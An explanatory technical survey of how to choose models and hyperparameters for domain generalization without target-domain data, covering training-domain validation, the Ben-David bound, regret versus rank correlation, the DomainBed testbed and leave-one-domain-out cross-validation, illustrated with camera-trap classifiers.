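# Model selection and hyperparameter tuning without access to target-domain data

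## Choosing a model for an unseen domain

Model selection means choosing which trained version of a model to keep. Developers usually test every version on labelled examples not used in training and keep the one that scores highest. This works well as long as the model will later be used on the same kind of data. It is much less reliable when the developer has no data from the place where the model will be used, such as a hospital that has not yet shared any scans.

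Wildlife cameras are a common test case. Ecologists fix a camera trap in one spot, passing animals trigger it, and a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of several classes) identifies the species in each picture. Suppose a team has labelled pictures from three cameras and wants a classifier for a fourth, which it will install next month. It trains twenty versions with different settings, and several do about equally well on new pictures from the three old cameras. The team has to choose one of them for the new site.

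Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much worse a classifier can perform at a new site. Using 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, they trained a classifier on ten locations and tested it on pictures taken on other days at those ten and on pictures from nine new ones. It misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of camera-trap models for British wildlife, attributes the gap largely to models learning to exploit the background, which stays the same in every picture from a fixed camera. Background probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because when Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, still more than twice as high at the new locations.

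Beery and colleagues saved two models from every experiment, one that they expected to do best at familiar locations and one that they expected to do best at new ones. They chose the second using pictures they had set aside from one further location, outside both the training and the test data. A team with three cameras would have to give up a third of its training sites to do the same.

### The setting and its terms

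A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one camera location, one hospital or one drawing style. Domain $d$ is a joint distribution $P_d(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The developer can use labelled examples from the training domains to fit and choose models, and the target domain is where the chosen model will have to work. Many papers call these the "source" and "test" domains. Domain generalization is the task of using several training domains to learn a model that works on an unseen target domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) traces the task to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues, who wanted to automate the sorting of cell measurements in medical laboratories.

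With a loss $\ell$ that measures the error on one example, the aim is a model $f$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

where $P_T$ is the target distribution. The developer has no sample from $P_T$, labelled or unlabelled. In the neighbouring problem of unsupervised domain adaptation, unlabelled target examples are available during training.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), ignores domains and minimizes the average loss over all $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. Zhu and colleagues give a variant that first averages the loss within each domain, so that a camera with many images does not outweigh one with few. A specialised method is a training algorithm designed to do better than ERM when the distribution shifts, typically by using information about which domain each example came from.

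Training produces many models, called candidates, each with its own combination of hyperparameters, checkpoint and random seed. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. A checkpoint is the model's state saved at one moment of training. The random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. A selection rule is a procedure for picking one candidate using the scores available before deployment.

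Regret measures how well a rule has done. If $A_T(c)$ is the target accuracy of candidate $c$, $c^*$ is the best candidate in the pool and $\hat c$ is the one that the rule picked, then

$$\text{regret} = A_T(c^*) - A_T(\hat c).$$

Only a researcher with labelled target data can identify which candidate performs best on the target domain. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, did so for pools of 64 hyperparameter settings on eight image tasks. Zaveri noted that the top setting may rank first partly by luck, because the measurement is noisy, and that better settings may lie outside the pool. The choice still mattered, since the best setting beat the median one by between 2.8 and 9.5 percentage points, depending on the task.

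A hyperparameter search can also produce good models that the selection method fails to pick. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) plots every model from its search, and some clearly have better target accuracy than the selected ones. This problem affected all the methods that try to correct for differences between domains, but the standard method was largely unaffected.

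### Why ordinary validation works, and where it stops

When the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the future data, validation is a matter of sampling. Each candidate $c$ has a true accuracy $A(c)$. Its score on $n$ independent held-out examples, $\hat A(c)$, is an average of $n$ right-or-wrong outcomes, so it is correct on average and strays less and less as $n$ grows. For $K$ candidates at once, a textbook bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives

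$$P\big(\text{some } |\hat A(c)-A(c)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2K e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the top-scoring candidate can be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. With 20 candidates and 10,000 held-out pictures, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.8 points at 95% confidence, so the gap is below 3.7 points in the worst case and usually much smaller. Since $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, trying many more increases it only slightly.

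Even here, the selected model's score tends to be too high, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours candidates whose scores were raised by chance. Careful developers therefore measure final accuracy on a third set of examples. Zaveri warns of the same bias in rules that choose among training-domain scores.

Under a shift the same argument goes through, but for the wrong quantity. Held-out pictures from the old cameras estimate $A_S(c)$, the accuracy on the training domains, and the team needs $A_T(c)$. Let $g(c)=A_T(c)-A_S(c)$ be the change that candidate $c$ undergoes on the way to the new site. Then

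$$\text{regret} \le 2\varepsilon + g(c^*) - g(\hat c).$$

More validation pictures shrink $\varepsilon$ but leave the rest unchanged. An equal drop in accuracy across all candidates hurts the user but doesn't affect the choice, because it cancels in the comparison. Unequal drops can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one candidate reaches 90% at the old cameras by relying on familiar backgrounds and falls to 55% at the new one, while another goes from 88% to 62%. Validation on the old cameras favors the first, with a regret of 7 points, and more pictures from those cameras would only make that choice more likely.

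Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that validation and test performance broadly agree when the data are identically distributed, but that there is no guarantee they will for an unseen domain. To learn anything about $g(c)$ from the old cameras' pictures, the team has to assume some relation between the old sites and the new one.

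### Selection as part of the method

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) centres its argument on the need to make an assumption when choosing a model without target data. It found that some earlier papers chose hyperparameters by rules of thumb that nobody had studied, and others did not describe the choice at all. Readers could not rule out that the target data had guided the choice, or tell whether a reported gain came from the new algorithm or from how it was tuned.

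"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that researchers had treated model selection as a detail of experimental design, when it is "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model", because any parameter of a model can be regarded as a hyperparameter. Every learning problem requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Domain generalization methods make different assumptions, and nobody knows in advance which are correct or what each implies for choosing hyperparameters. The paper therefore considers a method incomplete unless whoever proposes it also specifies how to choose its hyperparameters.

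The claim about hardness is the weakest part of the argument. Choosing among twenty finished candidates is a small statistical problem, as the bound above shows, and it is difficult because the target data is missing. The conclusion doesn't depend on the claim, though, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) removed the sentence from the version they published under the same title at the machine-learning conference ICLR. There they argue only from the need for assumptions.

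Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a penalty with an adjustable weight to the ordinary loss. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched for that weight between 0.1 and 100,000, a range across which IRM produces very different predictors. They also observe, in the published version, that most specialised methods behave like ERM at some setting. A claim that IRM beats ERM on unseen domains therefore also depends on the procedure for finding a good weight without looking at those domains.

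A more practical objection is that people rarely deploy a model without first checking it on at least a little target data. *Moment Alignment* (2025), which proposes a specialised method, argues that selection on the target domain is therefore the more realistic protocol. For camera traps, *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) finds that the cross-domain framing doesn't match what ecologists need, and instead evaluates models over the course of a deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves concede that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few.

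This is fair advice for users, and a team that can label some pictures from the fourth camera should do so. But choosing a model with target labels is a different problem from choosing one without them, and a result obtained with those labels is not evidence of how well a model will perform in months or at sites that have none.

### The DomainBed testbed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed, to compare methods on equal terms. It trains every method on the same data, with the same hyperparameter search effort and selection rules. Their July 2020 preprint covers seven image datasets and nine algorithms. The published version adds algorithms and reports somewhat different accuracies, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable. The figures below for DomainBed's design come from the preprint.

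| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 sets of handwritten digits in red or blue, with a different link between colour and label in each | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 rotations of handwritten digits, from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | 4 styles: art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 10,729 | 5 |
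| Office-Home | 4 styles: art, clipart, product pictures, real photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera-trap locations from Beery and colleagues' data | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

In six of DomainBed's seven datasets, a change of domain alters how the images look but probably not the relation between image and label, so one classifier could in principle be right in every domain. The exception is Colored MNIST, where the domain affects the labelling itself. DomainBed thus mostly leaves out cases where the best answer to the same input varies strongly with the domain, as when two annotators disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. Zhu and colleagues show that in such cases a model that ignores the domain is provably worse than one that has information about it.

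One of the nine algorithms is ERM. Of the eight specialised methods, three recur throughout the literature:

- IRM looks for features on which one and the same linear classifier is optimal in every training domain.
- CORAL pushes the features of different domains towards the same mean and covariance.
- GroupDRO trains like ERM but gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

The others are Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different domains; MLDG, which simulates transfer from some training domains to others; and DANN, C-DANN and MMD, which make the features of different domains hard to tell apart.

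DomainBed takes each domain of a dataset in turn as the target and trains on the others. For each algorithm and target, it draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per update) and any settings specific to the algorithm. It splits every domain 80/20. It trains on the larger part of each training domain, measures final accuracy on the larger part of the target domain, and uses the smaller parts only to choose hyperparameters. For the five datasets other than the two MNIST variants, training starts from ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet.

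Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then repeated the whole study three times, with new hyperparameters, initial weights and splits each time. Researchers had often reported error bars over seeds alone, which don't account for luck in the hyperparameter search. The protocol required training 45,900 networks, and later papers scaled it down because of the computation involved. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) kept the 20 trials but repeated them with two seeds, while *Moment Alignment* cut the trials to five for lack of time and computing power.

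Target data can still influence selection under this design. Yu and colleagues point out that a researcher can use earlier target results to narrow the search ranges, so that even a rule that uses no target data chooses from candidates already likely to do well on the target. Zaveri makes a similar point about the rules themselves, since someone may have used target results to design a rule that selects only on training-domain scores. He therefore developed a rule on two datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others.

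Pretraining can also expose a model to information about the target domain. Yu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on the training domains of Office-Home. It averaged 67.9% on the target domains, against 65.5% when they retrained the whole network, so ImageNet pretraining accounted for much of the success on these supposedly unseen domains. On PACS, which includes cartoons and sketches, retraining only the last layer scored 18 points lower than retraining the whole network, so how unseen a target is depends on the dataset.

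DomainBed chooses among the 20 combinations using each of three selection rules. When the target is the fourth camera of Terra Incognita, training-domain validation keeps the candidate with the best accuracy on the pooled smaller parts of the other three cameras' data. For each combination, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains three more models, each on two of those three cameras, and tests each model on the camera left out. It then averages the three accuracies and retrains the best combination on all three cameras. Oracle selection keeps the candidate with the best accuracy on the smaller part of the fourth camera's pictures, whose labels a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow oracle selection only one evaluation per combination, at the final checkpoint, and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark a method.

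## Validation on the training domains

Training-domain validation, the first of DomainBed's three rules, keeps the candidate with the best accuracy on held-out examples pooled from the training domains. If $V_d$ is the held-out part of training domain $d$ and $V$ is the pool, the choice is

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_d\ \sum_{(x,y)\in V_d}\mathbf{1}[f_c(x)=y].$$

Here $f_c$ is candidate $c$'s classifier, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rule needs no extra training and can score any checkpoint as easily as the final one. Pooling gives more weight to cameras with many pictures, which the developer can avoid by averaging the accuracies of the separate domains instead.

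Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the rule assumes training and target examples follow similar distributions. They cite a theorem that defines "similar" precisely.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that choose between two classes. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers open to the developer, $e_S(h)$ the error rate of classifier $h$ on the pooled training domains and $e_T(h)$ its error rate on the target. For every $h$ in $H$,

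$$e_T(h)\ \le\ e_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The last term, $\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\,[e_S(h)+e_T(h)]$, is the error of the best joint model. It is large when no single classifier does well in both places, for instance because the same picture calls for different labels. The middle term measures the divergence between the domains by how often classifiers disagree with each other:

$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|P_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-P_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big|.$$

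Two classifiers that agree on almost every picture from the old cameras and split on pictures from the new one make this term large.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target picture, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $e_T(h)\le e_T(h^*)+P_T[h\neq h^*]$. By the definition of $d$, $P_T[h\neq h^*]\le P_S[h\neq h^*]+\tfrac12 d$. On the training domains, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $P_S[h\neq h^*]\le e_S(h)+e_S(h^*)$. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

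Validation estimates only $e_S(h)$. Estimating the divergence would take unlabelled target pictures, and estimating $\lambda$ would take labelled ones. For a fixed $H$, both terms are the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the lowest validation error also has the lowest bound. It may not have the lowest target error, because candidates can lie at different distances below their bounds. In the earlier camera example, the two classifiers' errors rose from 10% to 45% and from 12% to 38%. If the last two terms add up to 40 points, the theorem bounds their target errors at 50% and 52%. Both bounds hold, but choosing the classifier with the lower bound gives a target error of 45% instead of 38%.

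The second step of the proof is where the difference between candidates disappears. It replaces the candidate's own change in disagreement, $\Delta(h)=P_T[h\neq h^*]-P_S[h\neq h^*]$, with the largest change that any pair of classifiers could show. Keeping the candidate's own change gives

$$e_T(h)\ \le\ e_S(h)+\Delta(h)+\lambda,$$

and $\Delta(h)$ may be large for a classifier that relies on the background and close to zero for one that relies on the animal. If the candidates also compute different features below their final layer, and one applies the theorem to that layer alone, then each candidate has its own divergence and its own $\lambda$ as well. The rule is safe only if the terms that validation leaves out vary little across candidates compared with the differences in validation error.

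The theorem is little help in checking this for large neural networks. Such a network can represent so many classifiers that some pair will probably agree on the training domains and disagree almost everywhere on the target. Then $\tfrac12 d$ is close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

### Rank correlation and regret

Validation can work in at least three senses: validation accuracy correlates with target accuracy over the whole pool, it ranks the best few candidates correctly, or the chosen candidate has low regret. Even in a tiny pool, one of these can hold while another fails. The following example uses invented accuracies, in percent.

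| Candidate | Validation accuracy | Target accuracy at site 1 | Target accuracy at site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 60 | 71 |
| B | 90 | 72 | 68 |
| C | 84 | 55 | 69 |
| D | 78 | 48 | 72 |
| E | 70 | 41 | 70 |

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, compares two orderings of $n$ candidates, where $\delta_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks. It runs from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones. At site 1 it is 0.9, because the validation ranking is correct except that it swaps A and B. That swap still makes the rule pick A instead of B, the best candidate, with a regret of 12 points.

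Validation helped at site 1, where its pick had a regret of 12 points, compared with an average of 16.8 for a random pick. Most of that benefit came from ruling out D and E, which an experienced developer might never have trained. Without them, the regret is still 12 but the rank correlation falls to 0.5, which shows that a few bad models in the pool can inflate the correlation.

At site 2, validation ranks the candidates badly (rank correlation −0.2), but the regret is only 1 point because they all perform similarly.

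The same thing happens with real models. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for choosing among 43 pretrained vision-language models, which match pictures to text, when no pictures from the task are available yet. The methods use written descriptions of the task and each model's accuracy on other tasks. On a traffic-sign dataset, an older method was better than the paper's own at identifying and ordering the top five models, but the paper's method picked the best model and the older one did not.

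Kwon and colleagues therefore judge methods by regret. They also divide the regret by the gap between the best model and the weakest one that is not an outlier, since a two-point loss matters more when all the models perform similarly. On that scale, A's results at the two invented sites differ less. It loses 12 points of a 31-point gap at site 1 (39%) and 1 point of a 4-point gap at site 2 (25%).

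### How well validation has ranked models

Much of the published evidence is about how accuracy on the training domain correlates with accuracy on other domains. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks of nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. They formed 172 pairs from 36 datasets, where both datasets in a pair had the same classes. They fine-tuned each network on one dataset of a pair, then measured its accuracy on held-out images from that dataset and on images from the other.

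The two accuracies formed four patterns when plotted against each other. On some pairs they rose together along a clear line, as earlier work had suggested they generally do. On others, the networks had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracies on the target. On some pairs every network failed on the target, and on the rest the points showed no clear trend. Wenzel and colleagues never found that better accuracy on familiar data systematically went with worse accuracy on the target.

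They concluded that maximizing accuracy on data from the training distribution is still a good strategy. Of all the measures they could compute on the training dataset, including calibration and robustness to artificially corrupted images, accuracy best predicted accuracy on the targets. Accuracy on other datasets from outside the training distribution was an even better predictor. The nine architectures ranked in nearly the same order by average error on the training distribution and on the targets. The best had errors of 10.1% and 36.4% respectively, and the worst had 14.5% and 44.3%.

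This is good evidence for using validation to choose an architecture, but weaker evidence for using it to choose among the candidates of one search. Wenzel and colleagues first narrowed the learning rate and the number of training epochs (passes through the training data) to four combinations, which included the best performers, so their pools held few unusual candidates. They also trained on one dataset at a time instead of pooling several domains.

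Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argued that earlier studies had missed cases where out-of-domain performance falls as in-domain performance rises, because of the models they sampled. They used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for testing whether a classifier can detect tumours in images from a hospital not seen in training. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. They then trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that pushes models trained in parallel to rely on different features.

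In nearly all ten groups, the standard models with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one. Most of the difference came from the number of epochs. The differences on familiar hospitals were small, and some of the patterns were visible only under magnification. The trend was obvious among the more varied models, whose accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on familiar hospitals and then fell.

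Teney and colleagues then kept only the standard models trained for ten epochs and put all ten groups on one plot. The falling lines disappeared, and the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported took their place. They also tested five more datasets, using ordinary training methods without encouraging variety, and found inverse correlations of differing strength on four. One was Waterbirds, where the classifier must tell land birds from water birds on misleading backgrounds. The epochs with the best accuracy on familiar data were clearly different from those with the best target accuracy, both within a training method and across methods.

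The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wenzel and colleagues accept that such trade-offs may exist but expect them to be uncommon in test sets that were not built to be adversarial. Teney and colleagues admit that their frequency is difficult to estimate. The Camelyon17 experiment is more relevant to a developer with one pool of candidates, because it varies the seed and training length of otherwise similar models. But it retrains only the last layer, and its clearest patterns come from a training method that few developers use. A negative correlation within a narrow range of accuracies also need not mean a large regret.

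Teney and colleagues also point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best validation accuracy cannot discover whether a rejected model did better on the target. The results of such a study therefore can't be evidence that validation was the right way to choose. This holds however often target accuracy falls as validation accuracy rises.

Two studies from 2026 are closer to the developer's problem. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 48 small networks for tasks in biology and compared each network's validation loss with its loss on the data meant to represent deployment. When the networks predicted molecular properties, the rank correlations between the two losses ranged from 0.44 to 0.77. One of the shifts they constructed made the predictions clearly worse than a random split did, but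 the correlation was still 0.72.

For drugs that the networks had not seen in training, the correlation was 0.19, and on two protein tasks it was about zero. One protein task required predictions for variants fitter than any in the training data. The validation examples came from the lower range, so they could not show which network would extrapolate well. The chosen network had a mean squared error of 22.92, against 20.58 for the best in the pool. The best network was typically four times as wide as the chosen one, with about twice the learning rate and less regularization. On the other protein task, there were almost no useful networks to choose from, because in 18 of 20 repetitions no network that passed a check for degenerate ones beat a constant prediction of the training average.

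In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) varied the severity of the shift. On seven engineering datasets, they used only training data to tune eight methods that predict a range for each value. Their score penalizes ranges that are too wide or miss the true value. For each method, dataset and seed, they compared how much tuning improved on the default settings on validation data and on test data.

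| Test data | Rank correlation between the two improvements | Share of cases in which tuning beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 0.33 | 59% |
| Mild shift, still overlapping the training data | 0.40 | 58% |
| Severe shift, such as ship speeds above any in training | 0.04 | 49% |

Under severe shift, tuning on the training data was no better than chance, but its effect on individual datasets could be large. Changing one method's kernel from the default, which controls how its predictions behave away from the data, made the score 419% worse on one dataset and 60% better on another.

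These two studies concern regression, where "severe shift" often means extrapolating beyond the training range of the inputs or the values to predict. Shifts in image tasks, such as new drawing styles or camera sites, may behave differently, but regrets can be large there too. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes. Validation on familiar combinations led to a test accuracy that was, on average, 9.26 points below the model's best at any time in training. Validation on unfamiliar combinations did slightly worse, with a gap of 9.97 points. This comparison is strict, because some of those peaks are due to luck.

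AI agents that train other models face the same difficulty. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), six agents worked on improving the same small language model on five tasks. Each agent could test its attempts on validation problems before submitting one system for a hidden test. The agent based on GPT-6-Astra had the best validation score on three tasks and tied for the best on a fourth, but it had the best test score only in software engineering. On the other two tasks where it led validation, Kimi-K3's system beat it on the hidden test, by 52.1% to 49.7% in tool use and by 22.4% to 13.5% in operating a computer terminal.

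The terminal task also shows that systems with the same validation score can have very different test scores. Three agents submitted systems that had each solved 12 of the 50 validation problems, and these systems scored 22.4%, 13.5% and 8.9% on the test.

Not all of this can be attributed to distribution shift. With only 50 problems, a score of 24% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the ties and small leads may mean little. Two of the five tasks, software engineering and one of the two tool-use tasks, drew their validation and test problems from the same benchmark. The validation leader came first on one of these and lost by 2.4 points on the other. On the terminal task, where validation used a different benchmark, it lost by 8.9 points. A larger loss there is what one would expect if shift mattered, but this comparison uses only a few final scores, and each agent chose from its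 own attempts rather than from a common pool.

### What a positive correlation leaves open

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the leading datasets they examined do not test the kind of robustness that many specialised methods are meant to provide. In these datasets, accuracy on familiar data has a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the target. The paper derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and shows that the strong correlation between the two accuracies disappears when those conditions hold. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere, such as the link between cows and grass. On this account, the usual correlation between the accuracies may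 reflect the choice of datasets rather than a rarity of harmful shortcuts.

Validation may rank models well on popular benchmarks because those benchmarks contain few shifts that would mislead it, so its success there is limited evidence that it will select good models elsewhere. But if researchers keep only the datasets without a positive correlation between training-domain and target-domain performance, validation is bound to do badly on them, and its failures don't show how often developers will face such shifts in real deployments.

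Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, examined subsets of the target datasets. On Terra Incognita, they trained 2,980 models on three camera locations and tested them on a fourth. Across all 6,122 pictures from the fourth location, the correlation between accuracy on the training locations and accuracy on the fourth was 0.89. They then searched for the subset of those pictures with the most negative correlation, and found one of about 1,000 pictures, or 16% of the total, with a correlation of −0.77. On that subset, models with higher validation accuracy tended to do worse.

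With thousands of pictures to choose from, a search for a negative correlation might succeed by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by using one set of models to find the pictures and a separate set to measure the correlation. Randomly chosen pictures kept the positive correlation, and the pictures that models got wrong most often had a correlation near zero, so the effect was not just a matter of difficulty. The size of the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 varied widely:

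| Dataset | Target domain | Target examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | one of five hospital systems | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | demographic subgroups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 | hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | camera location 46 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
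| PACS | sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A developer could not find these subsets in advance, because the search uses the target labels. If the new site produces the same mix of pictures as location 46, validation will still rank a wide range of models well. But the mix may differ. Pictures outside the Terra Incognita subset looked like the training data, with animals in the centre of the frame in daylight. Those inside it included half-hidden animals and infrared shots. At a site where most animals pass at night, the harmful cases could make up much more than a sixth of the total.

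It is unsettled how often the positive correlation misleads in this way. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the correlation is "often" a product of mixing unlike examples, but in the published version they wrote only that it "can be".

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the correlation between accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on the target domain. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break it. In the 2024 preprint, the correlation on a version of Colored MNIST was positive with few wrong labels and negative with many. It stayed positive even with many wrong labels if training stopped before the models had fitted them. So if the pictures from a developer's old cameras are carelessly labelled, validation can favour the wrong model even when neither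 the cameras nor the animals are unusual.

### Saturation and shortcuts

Validation accuracy saturates when nearly every candidate gets nearly every held-out example right. Two classifiers that both score 99% can disagree on at most 2% of the validation pictures, but they can disagree on any share of the target pictures. With 1,000 validation pictures, a score near 99% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the choice among such candidates is largely luck.

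In most of the vertical lines that Wenzel and colleagues found, accuracy on familiar data had saturated near 100%. They considered whether these data were too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If so, the same networks should have performed best on every target, but the ranking seemed largely random across dataset pairs. A harder set of validation images from the same domains might therefore not have helped. The training data were consistent with several solutions, and which of them worked depended on the target.

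Saturation can also make a study look more informative than it is. Teney and colleagues make this criticism of the benchmark Spawrious. Its designers tuned every method for the best accuracy on familiar data, reached 98–99% with all of them, and then reported no correlation between familiar and target accuracy. With so little variation in familiar accuracy, a correlation would have been hard to detect. Scores can also level off within a single training run, as they do on the language benchmark COGS.

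Shortcuts cause a different problem, in which validation separates the candidates clearly but ranks them in the wrong order. Suppose the three old cameras photograph two species, one active by day and the other by night. A classifier that only checks whether a picture was taken in daylight or infrared is right 95% of the time at these cameras. Another classifier uses the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time at any site. At the fourth camera, hikers disturb the animals during the day, so both species come out at night and lighting no longer distinguishes them. The first classifier's accuracy drops to 50% there, even though it scores 10 points higher than the second in validation on the old cameras.

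Data from several domains help only if the shortcut fails badly enough in some of them. If one of the three old cameras, each with equally many pictures, already stood on a busy trail, the lighting classifier would score 50% there and 80% overall, and validation would choose the other classifier. If it scored 70% at that camera, its overall score would be 86.7% and validation would still choose it, because pooling lets strong results at two sites make up for a poor one at the third.

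Teney and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, adding a feature to the model can lower the training-domain error and raise the target error. This can happen when the feature correlates strongly with the label in training but much more weakly on the target.

In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models with three specialised methods, including IRM and CORAL, and found that checkpoints with high validation accuracy did badly on the target domain. They attribute much of this to spurious correlations shared by the training and validation sets, and they propose balancing the validation set. They first train a model to predict a picture's domain given its class, which requires it to represent the other features that differ between domains, such as the background. They then match each validation picture with one that is similar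 in these features but belongs to the other class, such as a camel on grass for a cow on grass. Relying on the grass does not improve a classifier's accuracy on the balanced set.

This method needs no target data, and Li and colleagues report large gains on datasets with strong spurious correlations. But their main results also balance the training batches in the same way, so those gains don't isolate the effect of better selection. The method also depends on the shortcut differing between the training domains. If the night-active species appears in infrared equally often at all three old cameras, the lighting doesn't help to tell the cameras apart once the species is known. Nothing in the first stage would then make the model represent the lighting, and the balanced validation set could still favour the lighting classifier.

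## Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation

Training-domain validation scores a model only on domains it was trained on, so it can miss a reliance on familiar backgrounds. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation can detect this reliance because it tests models trained with each combination of hyperparameters on a domain left out of training.

In the published version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz illustrate the rule with training domains A, B and C and target D. Each combination is trained on B and C and tested on A, then on A and C and tested on B, then on A and B and tested on C. The combination with the best average goes into a final model trained on all three. With $n$ training domains, the choice is

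$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{d=1}^{n}A_d(f_{\theta,-d}),$$

where $f_{\theta,-d}$ is the inner model trained with hyperparameters $\theta$ on every training domain except $d$, and $A_d$ is accuracy on domain $d$.

With three training domains, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation takes 60 inner fits and one final fit for 20 hyperparameter combinations. Training-domain validation takes 20 fits and needs no final fit, because the chosen model is already one of them. A benchmark that uses each domain as the target in turn can reuse some fits, because a model trained without A and D can be scored on A when D is the target and on D when A is the target. DomainBed's selection code, Facebook's *model_selection.py*, reads its inner scores from runs that leave out two domains. On a four-domain dataset, each combination then needs ten fits to cover every target, compared with four under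 training-domain validation.

Few papers run the many experiments that leave-one-domain-out cross-validation requires. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022), which proposes a network architecture, counts 61 experiments to cover five datasets with this method and notes that recent work rarely reports it. According to the benchmark *HAROOD* (2025), most studies that recognize human activities from sensor data use training-domain validation.

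Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation scores hyperparameters, not finished models. The developer discards the inner models and trains a final model with a new random seed. The rule therefore can't choose between two seeds, or between downloaded models whose training the developer can't repeat. It can choose how long to train. Facebook's code does this by averaging the inner models' accuracies at each saved step, then picking the combination of hyperparameters and step with the highest average.

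### Domains as draws from a distribution

According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the rule assumes that the training and target domains are drawn from the same distribution over domains, and that the aim is the best expected performance under that distribution. If the draws are independent, each inner model is tested on a domain it was not trained on, just as the final model will be. The average score for $\theta$ is then an unbiased estimate of how well a model trained with $\theta$ on $n-1$ domains does on a new one. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) calls training-domain validation, by contrast, an optimistically biased estimate of performance on unseen domains.

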